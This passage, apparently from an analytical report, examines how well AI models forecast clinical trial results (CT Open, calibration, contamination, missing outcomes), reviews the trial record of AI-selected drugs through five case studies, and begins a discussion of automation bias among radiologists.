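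Retrieval helps only modestly. Giving a model about 15 similar finished trials raised seven of the twelve scores in the table by less than a point and lowered one. The only statistically significant gain in balanced accuracy was Opus 4.5's on the Summer endpoint questions. The retrieved trials were usually relevant, but the models overlooked important differences. In one case, a small open model found a comparable trial called MARVEL but missed that MIRACLE, the trial it was forecasting, was enrolling exactly the patients MARVEL had excluded. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that retrieving animal studies and similar evidence made the forecasts worse.

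*DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method from the same team, in which the model starts from a retrieved, finished trial and changes one feature at a time until that trial matches the new one. The model first adjusts the number of patients, then the treatment, the endpoint and the rules on who may enrol, estimating a new result at each step. With seven different starting trials, GPT-5 scored 80.8 on 701 Summer 2025 questions, compared with 69.4 when it answered directly and 72.4 with ordinary retrieval. These are macro-F1 scores, which also give equal weight to successes and failures. Starting seven times from the same trial gave only 75.8, so the variety of past trials seems to matter.

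An 11-point improvement is large, but the method's developers also built the test, and they were working after the trial results had come out. Even if no answers leaked into the models, a team that can compare several versions of its method on the same questions will tend to report one that makes the method look good. Forecasts submitted before the results exist would be better evidence.

For a company that wants to use such a model, the biggest gap in CT Open is the lack of calibration results. The models had to give probabilities, but Wang and colleagues report only how often the favoured answer was right. A committee can compare a forecast with its funding threshold only if the forecast is calibrated, and 74% accuracy does not show that it is.

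### Had the models seen the answers?

Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data or search results, may have inflated the scores in the endpoint columns. Opus 4.5's training data extend to the end of August 2025, seven months past the Winter cutoff, so they may include results from the Winter trials. Its balanced accuracy on endpoint questions was 80% on the Winter set and 58% on the Summer set, whose results came out too late for its training data. Wang and colleagues cite this uneven performance as a reason to use fresh tests.

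Opus 4.5's drop is weak evidence of contamination, because GPT-5, which Wang and colleagues don't flag as contaminated on either set, fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%. The classical models, which could not have memorized the answers, also fell by about five points. On superiority questions, Opus 4.5 did better on the later set, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce.

The two sets also differ in ways that could explain much of the fall. Primary endpoints, the results that mainly decide whether a trial succeeds, make up 54% of outcomes in the Winter set and 34% in the Summer set. Only 14 of the 80 Winter endpoint questions have a negative answer, so getting one more of those right adds 3.6 points to the score. Opus 4.5's score fell about three points more than GPT-5's, which is less than the effect of one such question. These results are therefore weak evidence that contamination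 helped Opus 4.5.

Koyun tried a cleaner comparison, using a single model and splitting the trials by date. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model whose training data end in December 2023. Including the drug's identity in the input reduced the model's error by 10% on trials whose results could have been in its training data, and by 1% on 152 trials that finished later. We would expect this pattern from memorization, but the uncertainty in the difference (from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 6) is too wide to show whether memorization explains it.

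The input to a predictor can also reveal a trial's result. After a trial ends, its sponsor adds descriptions of the patient groups to the registry entry, and the wording can hint at the outcome, so Koyun removed these descriptions from the prompts. The number of patients can also be a hint if the entry shows how many people actually enrolled, because a trial that stopped early for lack of benefit will have unusually few. A predictor trained on finished entries may then score well in testing by recognizing trials that ended early, but lose that advantage on trials that haven't started.

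### How much the forecasts depend on the drug

Koyun tested whether a committee that pays for an AI forecast of trial success would learn anything about its drug. Each model forecast the same trials twice, once with full information and once with the drug's name and description removed. If the second run is just as accurate, the model's forecasts don't depend on knowing the drug.

The data came from 7,207 Phase II and III trials with posted results. The models had to predict the difference in outcomes between the treatment and comparison groups. The main test covered 655 trials whose results appeared in 2023 or later. The table shows how much of the error each model removed compared with predicting the same average difference for every trial.

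| Model | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% |

The classical model did worse when it had the drug information. It had learned which diseases, endpoints and comparators go with large differences, and the drug's name only added noise. Claude Sonnet 5 removed 46% of the error without knowing the drug, and knowing the drug reduced the remaining error by 20%. Koyun estimates that a perfect predictor could remove about 91% of the error and that the rest is random variation between patients.

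This test probably understates how much the models know about drugs, because the text still contains clues about a drug after its name is hidden. From those clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly guessed the class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time. Sonnet 5 also seems to use the drug information sensibly. When Koyun swapped the treatment and comparison groups, Sonnet 5's prediction changed direction in 86% of cases, compared with 7% for the classical model. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as a hay fever tablet in a heart disease trial, made Sonnet 5's predictions worse than leaving the drug out.

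Sonnet 5 was also overconfident. Koyun, the study's only author, asked it for ranges that should contain the true difference 90% of the time, but they contained it only 70% of the time. The smaller language models' ranges contained it 58% to 63% of the time. Koyun concludes that a model with some real skill and this much overconfidence is more dangerous in decision-making than one with no skill. That seems too strong if the company checks the ranges and widens them, but it is fair if a committee takes them at face value. The ranges still had some value, since in the quarter of cases where Sonnet 5 gave its narrowest ranges, its average error was less than half the overall figure.

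In CT Open too, the classical models relied on features that have no obvious connection with a drug's biology. Wang and colleagues shuffled one type of information at a time and measured how far the score fell. For the logistic regression, shuffling the trial countries lowered the score by 1.7 points and shuffling the type of sponsor lowered it by 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the standardized drug terms. (The random forest relied more on the drug terms than on the type of sponsor, and other parts of the text given to both models could also identify the drug.) Country and sponsor type may be good predictors, since experienced sponsors may run better trials, but they are the same for every drug in a company's portfolio, so they can't help the company choose between two of its own drugs.

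A small dataset makes this problem worse. In a student project at Purdue University with Johnson & Johnson, molecular weight was among the strongest predictors of success across 93 trials. Weight might matter because it indicates the type of drug, and perhaps the type of disease, since antibodies weigh hundreds of times more than the active ingredient of a typical pill. But that gives a committee no reason to prefer one antibody to a slightly heavier one.

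The correlation could also be a coincidence. With 93 trials, a feature unrelated to success has a 5% chance of showing a correlation stronger than about 0.2, positive or negative. A team that tries 50 such features should expect two or three to pass that mark, and the strongest to reach about 0.26. Holding back a fifth of the trials for testing gives a test set of only 19, so one lucky prediction raises the measured accuracy by about five percentage points. The only real remedies are more trials and a reason, settled in advance, to think the feature matters.

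### Developers' own figures

The accuracy figures that developers publish are usually higher than CT Open's, and most of the difference may come from how they measured accuracy. Insilico, the AI drug design company, claims 79% accuracy for trials that it forecast in advance. Forecasting in advance is the right method because nobody can train on a result that doesn't exist yet, but the figure needs a baseline for comparison. In Phase II, where 72% of programmes fail, someone who always predicted failure would be right 72% of the time. Over a set of 100 Phase II forecasts, they would still have about a one in fourteen chance of scoring 79% or higher. Accuracy also counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%, so it can't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

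OpenAI and Babylon claim a rise in AUC from 0.65 to 0.84 for their model. That would be a big improvement, from ranking a success above a failure 65% of the time to doing so 84% of the time. But any AUC depends on which trials are in the test. If a test contained equal numbers of Phase II and Phase III programmes, with the industry's average pass rates of 28% and 55%, a model that scored programmes only by phase, with Phase III above Phase II, would have an AUC of 0.64. To be useful to a committee, a high AUC has to hold up within a single phase, and preferably within a single disease. An AUC of 0.84 also doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

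Doane used data on 101,145 completed trials to build separate models for each phase, training them on trials from before 2019 and testing them on later ones. His classical models reached an AUC of 0.64, and a model based on BioBERT, an earlier language model for medical text, reached 0.74. The BioBERT model had a Brier score of 0.185, which he describes as 40% less error than industry benchmarks would give. He tested his own model, and his employer, the drug company Biogen, helped pay for his degree.

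The BioBERT model's 40% improvement over the industry benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmarks did poorly on this dataset. The improvement implies that their Brier score was about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from forecasting 50% for every trial. This is probably because the benchmarks describe how often drug programmes move to the next phase, while the labels describe whether individual trials succeeded. The model's improvement is 26% over the 50% forecast, and would be no more than that over a forecast of the dataset's own average success rate. Unlike AUC, a Brier score penalizes bad calibration, but it combines calibration and ranking in one number, so a committee would still need to see forecasts and outcomes side by side.

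Doane also acknowledges that a model working from the registry lacks the results of the drug's earlier trials unless someone supplies them, a limitation that applies to most of these tools. The company's experts have those results, which are probably the best evidence available.

### Trials with no public result

All of these models learn from trials whose results someone chose to publish. According to Koyun, sponsors post results on the registry for only a minority of the trials whose results are due, and the type of sponsor is the strongest predictor of whether they post them.

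If failed trials are less likely to be published, models trained on published results will overestimate how often trials succeed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 trials succeed, and sponsors publish 90% of the successes and half of the failures. The public record will contain 360 successes and 300 failures, a success rate of about 55% instead of 40%. A model that fits this record perfectly will predict too many successes for new drugs, and testing it on other published trials won't reveal the error because they have the same bias.

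CT Open probably has some of this bias. The answer to its endpoint questions is "yes" 83% of the time in the Winter set and 75% in the Summer set, while Zheng and colleagues found that about half of 14,451 Phase II and III trials with posted results missed their primary objectives. Part of the difference arises because some of the questions concern secondary endpoints or require only one group of patients to benefit. But each test set covers only results that came out within a few months, and companies tend to announce good news quickly.

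Programmes that a company stops are a harder problem, because they have no result to publish. Imagine that a tool assesses 100 programmes, recommends "go" for 40 and "stop" for 60, and the company follows every recommendation. Of the 40 that go ahead, 20 succeed. The company knows nothing about the other 60, and two very different tools would produce the same record:

| | Good tool | Useless tool |
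|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 40 that went ahead | 20 | 20 |
| Drugs that would have succeeded among the 60 stopped | 6 | 30 |
| Success rate after "go" | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate after "stop" | 10% | 50% |

The useless tool's recommendations were no better than chance, and following them meant discarding 30 good drugs. The company sees a 50% success rate with both tools, which is well above the industry average, so managers will probably be pleased with either one.

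The two tools are right 74 and 50 times out of 100. If the company filled the gap by counting every stopped programme as a failure, both would appear to be right 80 times, with 20 correct "go" recommendations and 60 correct "stop" recommendations. Retraining a tool on those records would make the problem worse, because it would train the tool to treat the drugs it rejected as failures and to reject similar ones with more confidence.

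Large drug databases can have the same problem for reasons unrelated to AI. *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2026), an economic study, assigns zero lifetime sales to 10,873 abandoned projects out of 13,595. This is correct for calculating what companies earned, but it would be misleading as training data for a model that predicts success, because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons.

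### Recording forecasts and testing the "stop" advice

The easiest safeguard is to record each forecast before the result is known, along with the date, the model version, its inputs, the probability it gave and the exact definition of success. Otherwise people tend to remember the forecasts that came true, and they can later count a trial as a success because it did well on a secondary endpoint, even though it missed its main one.

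CT Open applies this rule to all participants. In its first live round, they had to submit their forecasts by 31 May 2026 for trials with results expected over the following three months, and Wang and colleagues scheduled the leaderboard for early September. Participants may use any method, including unrestricted web searches, because the results are not yet public at the submission deadline.

A company that logs only its own programmes will need a long time to check whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose it has 50 finished programmes to which the model gave a 30% chance of success. If the model is perfectly calibrated, about 15 should succeed, but anything from 9 to 21 would be unsurprising. The company could not tell this model from one that gives a 30% chance to programmes that succeed only 20% of the time. Few companies have even 50 finished programmes with similar predicted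 probabilities.

A company can test the tool faster by forecasting other companies' trials. Sponsors post results for well over a thousand Phase II and III trials each year, and with 600 forecasts of 30%, the margin of error shrinks to about plus or minus four percentage points. This also avoids part of the missing-outcome problem, because the tool's advice doesn't influence whether competitors go ahead with a trial. However, outcomes are still missing for drugs that competitors' own committees abandoned. The test also measures the model's accuracy only with public information, and its accuracy might be different with the company's confidential data.

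To find out what happens to drugs that the tool rejects, somebody has to develop a few of them. In the example above, the company could pick six of the 60 rejected programmes at random and advance them. The chance that at least two of the six succeed is 89% with the useless tool and 11% with the good one, so the result would give a strong hint about which kind of tool the company has, but not proof.

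The choice has to be random. If managers pick the six they find most promising, a high success rate may only show that the managers have good judgement. Companies already override their tools sometimes, and those cases are worth recording, but they have the same weakness because they weren't chosen at random.

The experiment would be expensive. At the average of $21 million for a Phase II trial, six trials would cost $126 million, all spent on drugs that the tool predicts will fail. Giving patients those drugs would also be hard to justify to an ethics board unless the other evidence for each drug is good. For late-stage trials, a company would probably restrict the experiment to programmes just below the funding threshold, where the expected loss is small. That would show whether the threshold is in the right place, but it would reveal little about the drugs that the tool ranked lowest.

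The objection is much weaker earlier in development. If software ranks 10,000 molecules and chemists make the top 50, making ten more from further down the list costs little and gives results within weeks. Those results would show whether the tool can pick molecules that work in the laboratory, but not whether it can pick drugs that work in patients.

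## What happened to drugs that AI selected

Enough AI-selected drugs have entered trials to give a rough picture of how they perform in Phase I. Few have Phase II results so far, and hardly any have finished Phase III.

### The aggregate record

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) were the first to count these drugs, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechs, companies built around AI from the start, and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. They reported success rates of 88% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives as 21 of 24 compounds and 4 of 10.

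The 75% Phase I rate that Roland reports for IQVIA is more recent and in some ways better evidence. It covers the latest three-year window, and IQVIA compared AI-enabled programmes at small companies with programmes at similar companies that did not use AI. IQVIA also verified AI's involvement in each programme instead of accepting companies' own descriptions. In Phase II the AI-enabled programmes did about as well as their peers, and too few have finished Phase III to analyse. Roland warns that the group is fairly small. Success rates across the industry did not change from the year before.

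PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investments, also put the Phase II success rate at 40% but called it an improvement over an industry average of 29%, BioSpace reports. Jayatunga and colleagues had compared the rate with a historical average of about 40% and found no advantage. PitchBook's figures, including its total of ten completed trials, match theirs so closely that it was probably describing the same drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer Phase II figure of 45%, also compared with 29%, and says that the data are limited.

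Ten trials are too few to show whether AI selection changes the success rate. With 4 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. If AI made no difference and each drug had the industry's 28% chance of success, four or more would pass about 30% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 70 completed Phase II programmes to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 45% from one of 29%.

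The Phase I result is harder to attribute to chance. The confidence interval for 21 successes out of 24 is about 68% to 97%, above the historical range of 40–65% used by Jayatunga and colleagues. But AI may not be the reason for the difference.

### What a Phase I pass is worth

A Phase I result mostly reflects the properties of the molecule, while a Phase II result also depends on whether the target matters in the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the two rates that AI is good at producing molecules with good properties but has not yet made choosing a target less risky. An essay in ProMarket goes further, claiming that AI has largely solved the problem of bad molecules, but results from 24 drugs with no control group are too little evidence for that claim.

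A different explanation, from Bender and colleagues, appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule. Suppose drugs against familiar targets pass Phase I 75% of the time and drugs against new targets pass 45%. A company with nine familiar targets for every new one would expect a 72% pass rate with no help from AI, while an industry with an even split would expect 60%. Roland's data fit this explanation, since most of the programmes in them used AI to design a molecule against a known target. He matched companies by size and type, but not by target.

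A high Phase I success rate could also mean that companies are reluctant to stop weak drugs. A start-up with two drugs and impatient investors has more reason to keep developing a weak one than a large company with forty. Roland argues that Phase II success would then fall, and that it hasn't. The reasoning is sound, but a moderate fall would be hard to detect in a small group of programmes.

A good safety result does not guarantee that a drug advances. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but its developers dropped it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Analysts could disagree about whether to count that as a Phase I success or a failure.

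These doubts matter because forecasts are based on the early rates. PitchBook predicted that the overall chance of success might rise from about 8% to 18%. Multiplying an 85% Phase I rate and a 40% Phase II rate by Chancellor's industry rates for Phase III and FDA review gives 17%, so the forecast more or less depends on the early figures holding. Replacing the 40% with the industry's 28% lowers the result to 12%. That would still be a large gain over 8%, if the extra drugs passing Phase I are as good as the ones that would have passed anyway.

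### Which drugs count

Jayatunga and colleagues included molecules and vaccines that AI discovered, old drugs for which AI proposed a new use, and any compound aimed at a target that AI found. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* objects that companies use the "AI-discovered" label inconsistently, for anything from drugs where AI helped find a starting molecule to drugs where it guided the whole process. It adds that many of the outcomes come from company announcements, which may favour good news.

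Few AI-selected drugs have late-stage results, and whether any has succeeded in Phase III depends on whether Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib counts as one, which is disputed. Zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, it came from physics-based simulations that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016, against a target that other work had already validated. Nimbus also used some machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists zasocitinib as the closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027, and says that as of October 2026 the FDA had fully approved no drug that AI discovered or designed.

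Five individual programmes give a better view of what the AI contributed and what else the companies knew.

### BEN-2293 for eczema

BenevolentAI, a London company, built a platform that searched scientific papers and biological data for new drug targets. For atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, the platform identified the Trk receptors, three related proteins on nerve and other cells, as a cause of both itch and inflammation. The company's scientists then designed BEN-2293, a topical drug that blocks all three receptors. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* describes the drug's appeal as treating both symptoms with fewer side effects than existing drugs.

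The idea also had a basis in research outside the platform. A 2021 review, *Involvement of Neuro-Immune Interactions in Pruritus With Special Focus on Receptor Expressions*, cites several studies that found raised levels of nerve growth factor, which activates TrkA, in people with eczema. Skin cells from these patients also carried more TrkA than usual. More than a decade earlier, another company, Creabilis, had taken a TrkA blocker into a Phase II eczema trial. That trial was probably the most relevant human evidence for BenevolentAI's decision, but the public record doesn't show how much weight the company gave it.

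BenevolentAI tested the drug in two parts. The plan in the Dutch trial registry, Onderzoek met mensen (2022), describes a first part in which patients treated increasing areas of skin. The risk assessment for the second part relied mainly on preclinical studies, plus safety and blood-level data from the first. According to Fierce Biotech, the company also saw a "trend" towards a useful effect in the early patients and went ahead with the second part because of it.

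In the second part, 49 patients used BEN-2293 and 42 used a placebo twice a day for 28 days. BenevolentAI (2023) announced that the drug had met its primary endpoint of safety. It had not significantly reduced itch or the area and severity of the eczema, although the company had designed the trial with enough patients to detect those effects. A database that counts any trial meeting its primary endpoint as a success would count this one, and it would be a misleading example for a model trained on that database to predict success.

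After the main comparisons had failed, the company pointed to an apparent benefit in patients with more of their skin affected (p = 0.03) and predicted a significant effect in those with at least 20% affected. But the trial admitted nobody with more than 30% affected, so its data on that group came only from patients with 20% to 30% affected. A team that runs five independent tests on a useless drug has a 23% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05.

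BenevolentAI did not pursue the subgroup. In May 2023 it said it would invest no more in BEN-2293 and proposed cutting up to about 180 jobs, as part of a plan to save £45 million. It had 363 permanent employees, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI makes deep cuts after midphase flop*, so up to about half could lose their jobs. The failed trial was only part of the cause, because biotech companies everywhere were struggling to raise money. BioPharma Dive counted about 3,200 layoffs across the industry in the first three months of that year. A deal agreed in 2021 had valued BenevolentAI at up to €1.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *London’s BenevolentAI lists on Euronext Amsterdam to boost drug discovery in Europe* (2022). In March 2025 the company left the stock exchange and merged into a private firm, Osaka Holdings, according to its *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting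 from Euronext Amsterdam* (2025).

The failure looks more like ordinary biological risk than over-reliance. Research from other laboratories supported the target, and the company ran a placebo-controlled trial and stopped when the drug failed. However, there is no measure of how often the platform's earlier targets had proved right. Choosing Trk over better-supported targets mainly because the platform ranked it first would have been over-reliance, but no public document shows that BenevolentAI did this.

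### Baricitinib for COVID-19

BenevolentAI's best-known success was finding a new use for an existing drug. In early 2020 its scientists searched the company's knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, for approved drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*, Richardson, Griffin and colleagues (2020) proposed baricitinib, Eli Lilly's pill for rheumatoid arthritis. They predicted that it would block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells, and also reduce inflammation.

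Nobody had yet shown that the drug helped against this virus. But thousands of arthritis patients had taken it, so doctors already knew a workable dose and the main side effects. Three large randomized trials then tested it in people hospitalized with COVID-19.

| Trial | Patients | Main result | Deaths within 28 days, with and without baricitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Median recovery in 7 days instead of 8 | 5.1% and 7.8% |
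| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | No significant reduction in patients who got worse or died | 8% and 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Fewer deaths | 12% and 14% |

*Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19* (Kalil, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of ACTT-2, in which every patient received the antiviral remdesivir, with or without baricitinib. The difference in deaths could have been chance. COV-BARRIER missed its primary endpoint but found a large difference in deaths. RECOVERY, a British trial, was big enough to settle whether baricitinib reduces deaths. It compared baricitinib plus usual care with usual care alone, and most patients in both groups were also taking steroids. Baricitinib reduced the risk of death by about 13%, preventing roughly one death for every 80 patients treated. The FDA approved baricitinib for some hospital patients in May 2022.

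A trial the size of BEN-2293's, with 91 patients, would almost certainly have missed this effect, because at RECOVERY's death rates each group would have had about six deaths. If BenevolentAI had owned baricitinib and tested it in a trial that small, the drug would probably have looked like another failed AI recommendation.

The success also doesn't confirm all of the reasoning behind the recommendation. Steroids and tocilizumab, which calm the immune system without blocking AAK1, also reduced COVID-19 deaths. Baricitinib may therefore have worked entirely through its known effect on inflammation, and a rheumatologist could have suggested it for that reason without a knowledge graph. One good pick from one company is also weak evidence of how often computer searches find drugs that work. Many other groups published computer-generated lists of possible COVID-19 drugs in 2020, and few of those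 drugs helped patients.

Doctors treated the recommendation of baricitinib as a reason to run trials, so they did not over-rely on it. Those trials provided the evidence for using the drug routinely. Lilly sells the drug, so BenevolentAI gained mainly in reputation. By the time BEN-2293 failed, the company had one real success, but finding a new use for an existing drug is little evidence of whether the same platform could find a new target for eczema.

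### REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation

Cerebral cavernous malformations are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can cause seizures and strokes. The drug candidate REC-994 came from research at the University of Utah that led to the founding of Recursion, an American AI drug company. Gibson, Zhu and colleagues (2015) described the work in *Strategy for Identifying Repurposed Drugs for the Treatment of Cerebral Cavernous Malformation*. They switched off a gene linked to the disease in human blood vessel cells, treated the cells with 2,100 known drugs and other compounds, and used machine learning on microscope images to find those that made the cells look healthy again.

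The software was the first of four filters. The researchers then tested whether the compounds restored the cells' function, next whether they reduced leaking from blood vessels in mice, and finally whether they reduced the number of lesions in the mice's brains. Vitamin D3 and tempol (which became REC-994) passed all four, and each cut the lesions by about half.

Recursion's Phase II trial randomly assigned 62 patients to one of two doses or a placebo for 12 months. In September 2024 the company reported that the drug was safe and that brain scans showed a trend towards smaller lesions at the higher dose. Neither patients nor their doctors reported an improvement in symptoms. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion ended the programme in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a critical review by Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), also cites the drug's limited efficacy.

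With about 20 patients in each group, a trend in brain scans can easily appear by chance. BenevolentAI had also continued because of a trend in a small group of patients. In both cases the trend came from a conventional trial, and a company that didn't use AI could have made the same decision.

Recursion stopped work on three drugs that month. Fortune (2025) describes this as cost-cutting after its merger with Exscientia, another AI drug company, while PharmaVoice attributes it to disappointing results for REC-994 and a setback with a drug for a nerve tumour disorder. Both explanations are probably true, so a count of stopped programmes is a poor measure of how many AI recommendations were wrong. Recursion is still developing other drugs, including REC-4881, which it licensed from Takeda after its AI suggested a use in an inherited bowel disease. Patients who took it had a median 43% fewer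 polyps after three months, and the trial runs until 2027.

REC-994 halved lesions in mice but did little for people, a common outcome in drug development. Its failure reflects weaknesses in the whole series of tests more than in the software. Recursion's record therefore gives little reason to suspect over-reliance on AI, though it does raise doubts about the cell and mouse models used to confirm the software's selection.

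### VRG50635 for ALS

Verge Genomics, a Californian company, looked for drug targets by analysing gene activity in tissue from people who had died of ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its software pointed to PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells manage and clear waste. Verge's drug VRG50635 blocks this enzyme.

Mouse models have a poor record in ALS, so starting with human tissue was reasonable, and other scientists had reached the same target, the enzyme PIKFYVE. Hung, Linares and colleagues (2023) found in *PIKFYVE inhibition mitigates disease in models of diverse forms of ALS* that blocking the enzyme helped diseased nerve cells survive in the laboratory and improved symptoms in animals.

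Verge tested the drug in healthy volunteers and then in a small early trial in patients, and ended the programme in December 2024. PharmaVoice calls it a high-profile setback and notes that the drug did not get past Phase I. This was an unusual Phase I failure because the trial in patients also looked for early signs of benefit. The drug may have failed because acting on its target did not help patients, in which case it should not count against AI's record for designing safe molecules.

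There is too little evidence to judge whether Verge relied too much on its software. That would require the trial's full results and an account of how far above other targets the software ranked PIKfyve. The independent laboratory work suggests that others might also have recommended PIKfyve. Very few drugs have slowed ALS, so the drug was likely to fail however Verge chose its target.

### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

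Rentosertib is the strongest case so far for AI, because Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The drug was developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software picked out TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation, and a second system designed molecules to block it. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months.

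Before treating patients, Insilico tested the drug in animals with scarred lungs, kidneys and skin, and then in 78 healthy volunteers. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the Phase IIa trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and compared three dosing schedules with a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo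 group.

That interval excludes zero, but it measures change from the patients' own starting point. The comparison with the placebo group matters more, and that group's interval ran from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml. The two groups differed by about 119 ml, with a rough interval from 11 ml worse than placebo to almost 250 ml better. The result is encouraging but could be due to chance. It also comes from the best of three groups, so some of the apparent benefit is probably the optimizer's curse, although larger doses tended to do better, which makes pure luck less likely.

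Insilico announced the start of Phase III in July 2026 and began dosing in September. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks, with the decline in forced vital capacity as the main endpoint. The trial should run until the end of 2029. It has more than four times as many patients as the earlier trial and treats them for over four times as long, so it should show much more clearly whether the drug works.

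Meanwhile, Insilico earned $106.3 million in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, mostly from licensing and payments for reaching milestones. Its co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that companies buying an existing candidate look at its efficacy, safety and other data and don't care whether AI or people made it. If that is how they decide, they are not over-relying on AI, even if the drug later fails. He says customers judge the AI platform itself when they hire Insilico to start a new project, which is harder to do well because they have no data on the drug yet.

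Rentosertib's progress doesn't show that Insilico was justified in relying on its software to choose TNIK. When the company made that choice, no one had measured how often the software's targets worked in patients, and a promising trial of a single target doesn't establish that rate. But Insilico tested the recommendation in animals and volunteers before patients, and it is now funding the trial most likely to prove the recommendation wrong.

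### Why a failed trial is weak evidence of over-reliance

BEN-2293, REC-994 and VRG50635 failed, and rentosertib passed its first test in patients. About three failures would also be expected among four drugs chosen without AI, because only 28% of drugs in the industry pass Phase II. These four drugs can't be used to estimate a success rate for AI because they are not a random sample. Journalists and reviewers write about the most prominent programmes.

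An outsider can learn very little from a single failure about how a company made its decision. Suppose half of all companies over-rely on their AI tools, and that their drugs pass Phase II 20% of the time, compared with 35% for the drugs of more careful companies. Over-reliance would then be doing serious harm, but one failed trial would raise the probability that a company over-relied only from 50% to 55%, because careful companies' drugs also fail often. One success would lower it to 36%, which is still too high to rule out over-reliance.

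The critics' stronger argument concerns the whole field. In August 2026, according to City News Service, an article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* argued that much of the field has become good at modelling data without proving that the models improve decisions about drugs. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said at a conference in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Ren agrees with the critics that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, and explains that too few have finished late-stage trials. Khairil and colleagues put the approval chances of AI-assisted programmes in the usual 8–12% range, but hardly any programmes have got far enough to support that estimate.

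Companies' claims to investors are easier to judge than their choice of drugs. In the press release announcing the failure of its eczema drug BEN-2293, BenevolentAI also described itself as well placed to deliver drugs "with a higher probability of clinical success" than traditional methods. Nobody had the data to support that in April 2023. Jayatunga and colleagues later found only ten AI-discovered drugs with Phase II results across the field, and no clear advantage among them. An investor who paid extra for BenevolentAI's shares because of this claim was relying on AI beyond its demonstrated accuracy, and that would have been true even if BEN-2293 had worked.

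## Why experts accept wrong recommendations

In experiments, scientists and doctors often accept wrong recommendations, and sometimes give up a correct answer to do so. They can usually check a recommendation because they know the subject and have other evidence, whereas an investor who believed BenevolentAI's claim about its success rate had little means of checking it. Most of the experiments involve doctors, because researchers can know the right diagnosis in advance.

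### Wrong advice about mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides the clearest demonstration. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

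Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

| Experience | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong grade more than half the time. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for only five months on average, which may explain their result.

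The size of the effect may be different in a real clinic. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap may come from right advice helping. Sánchez considers the study good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not a guide to how often it misleads them in practice.

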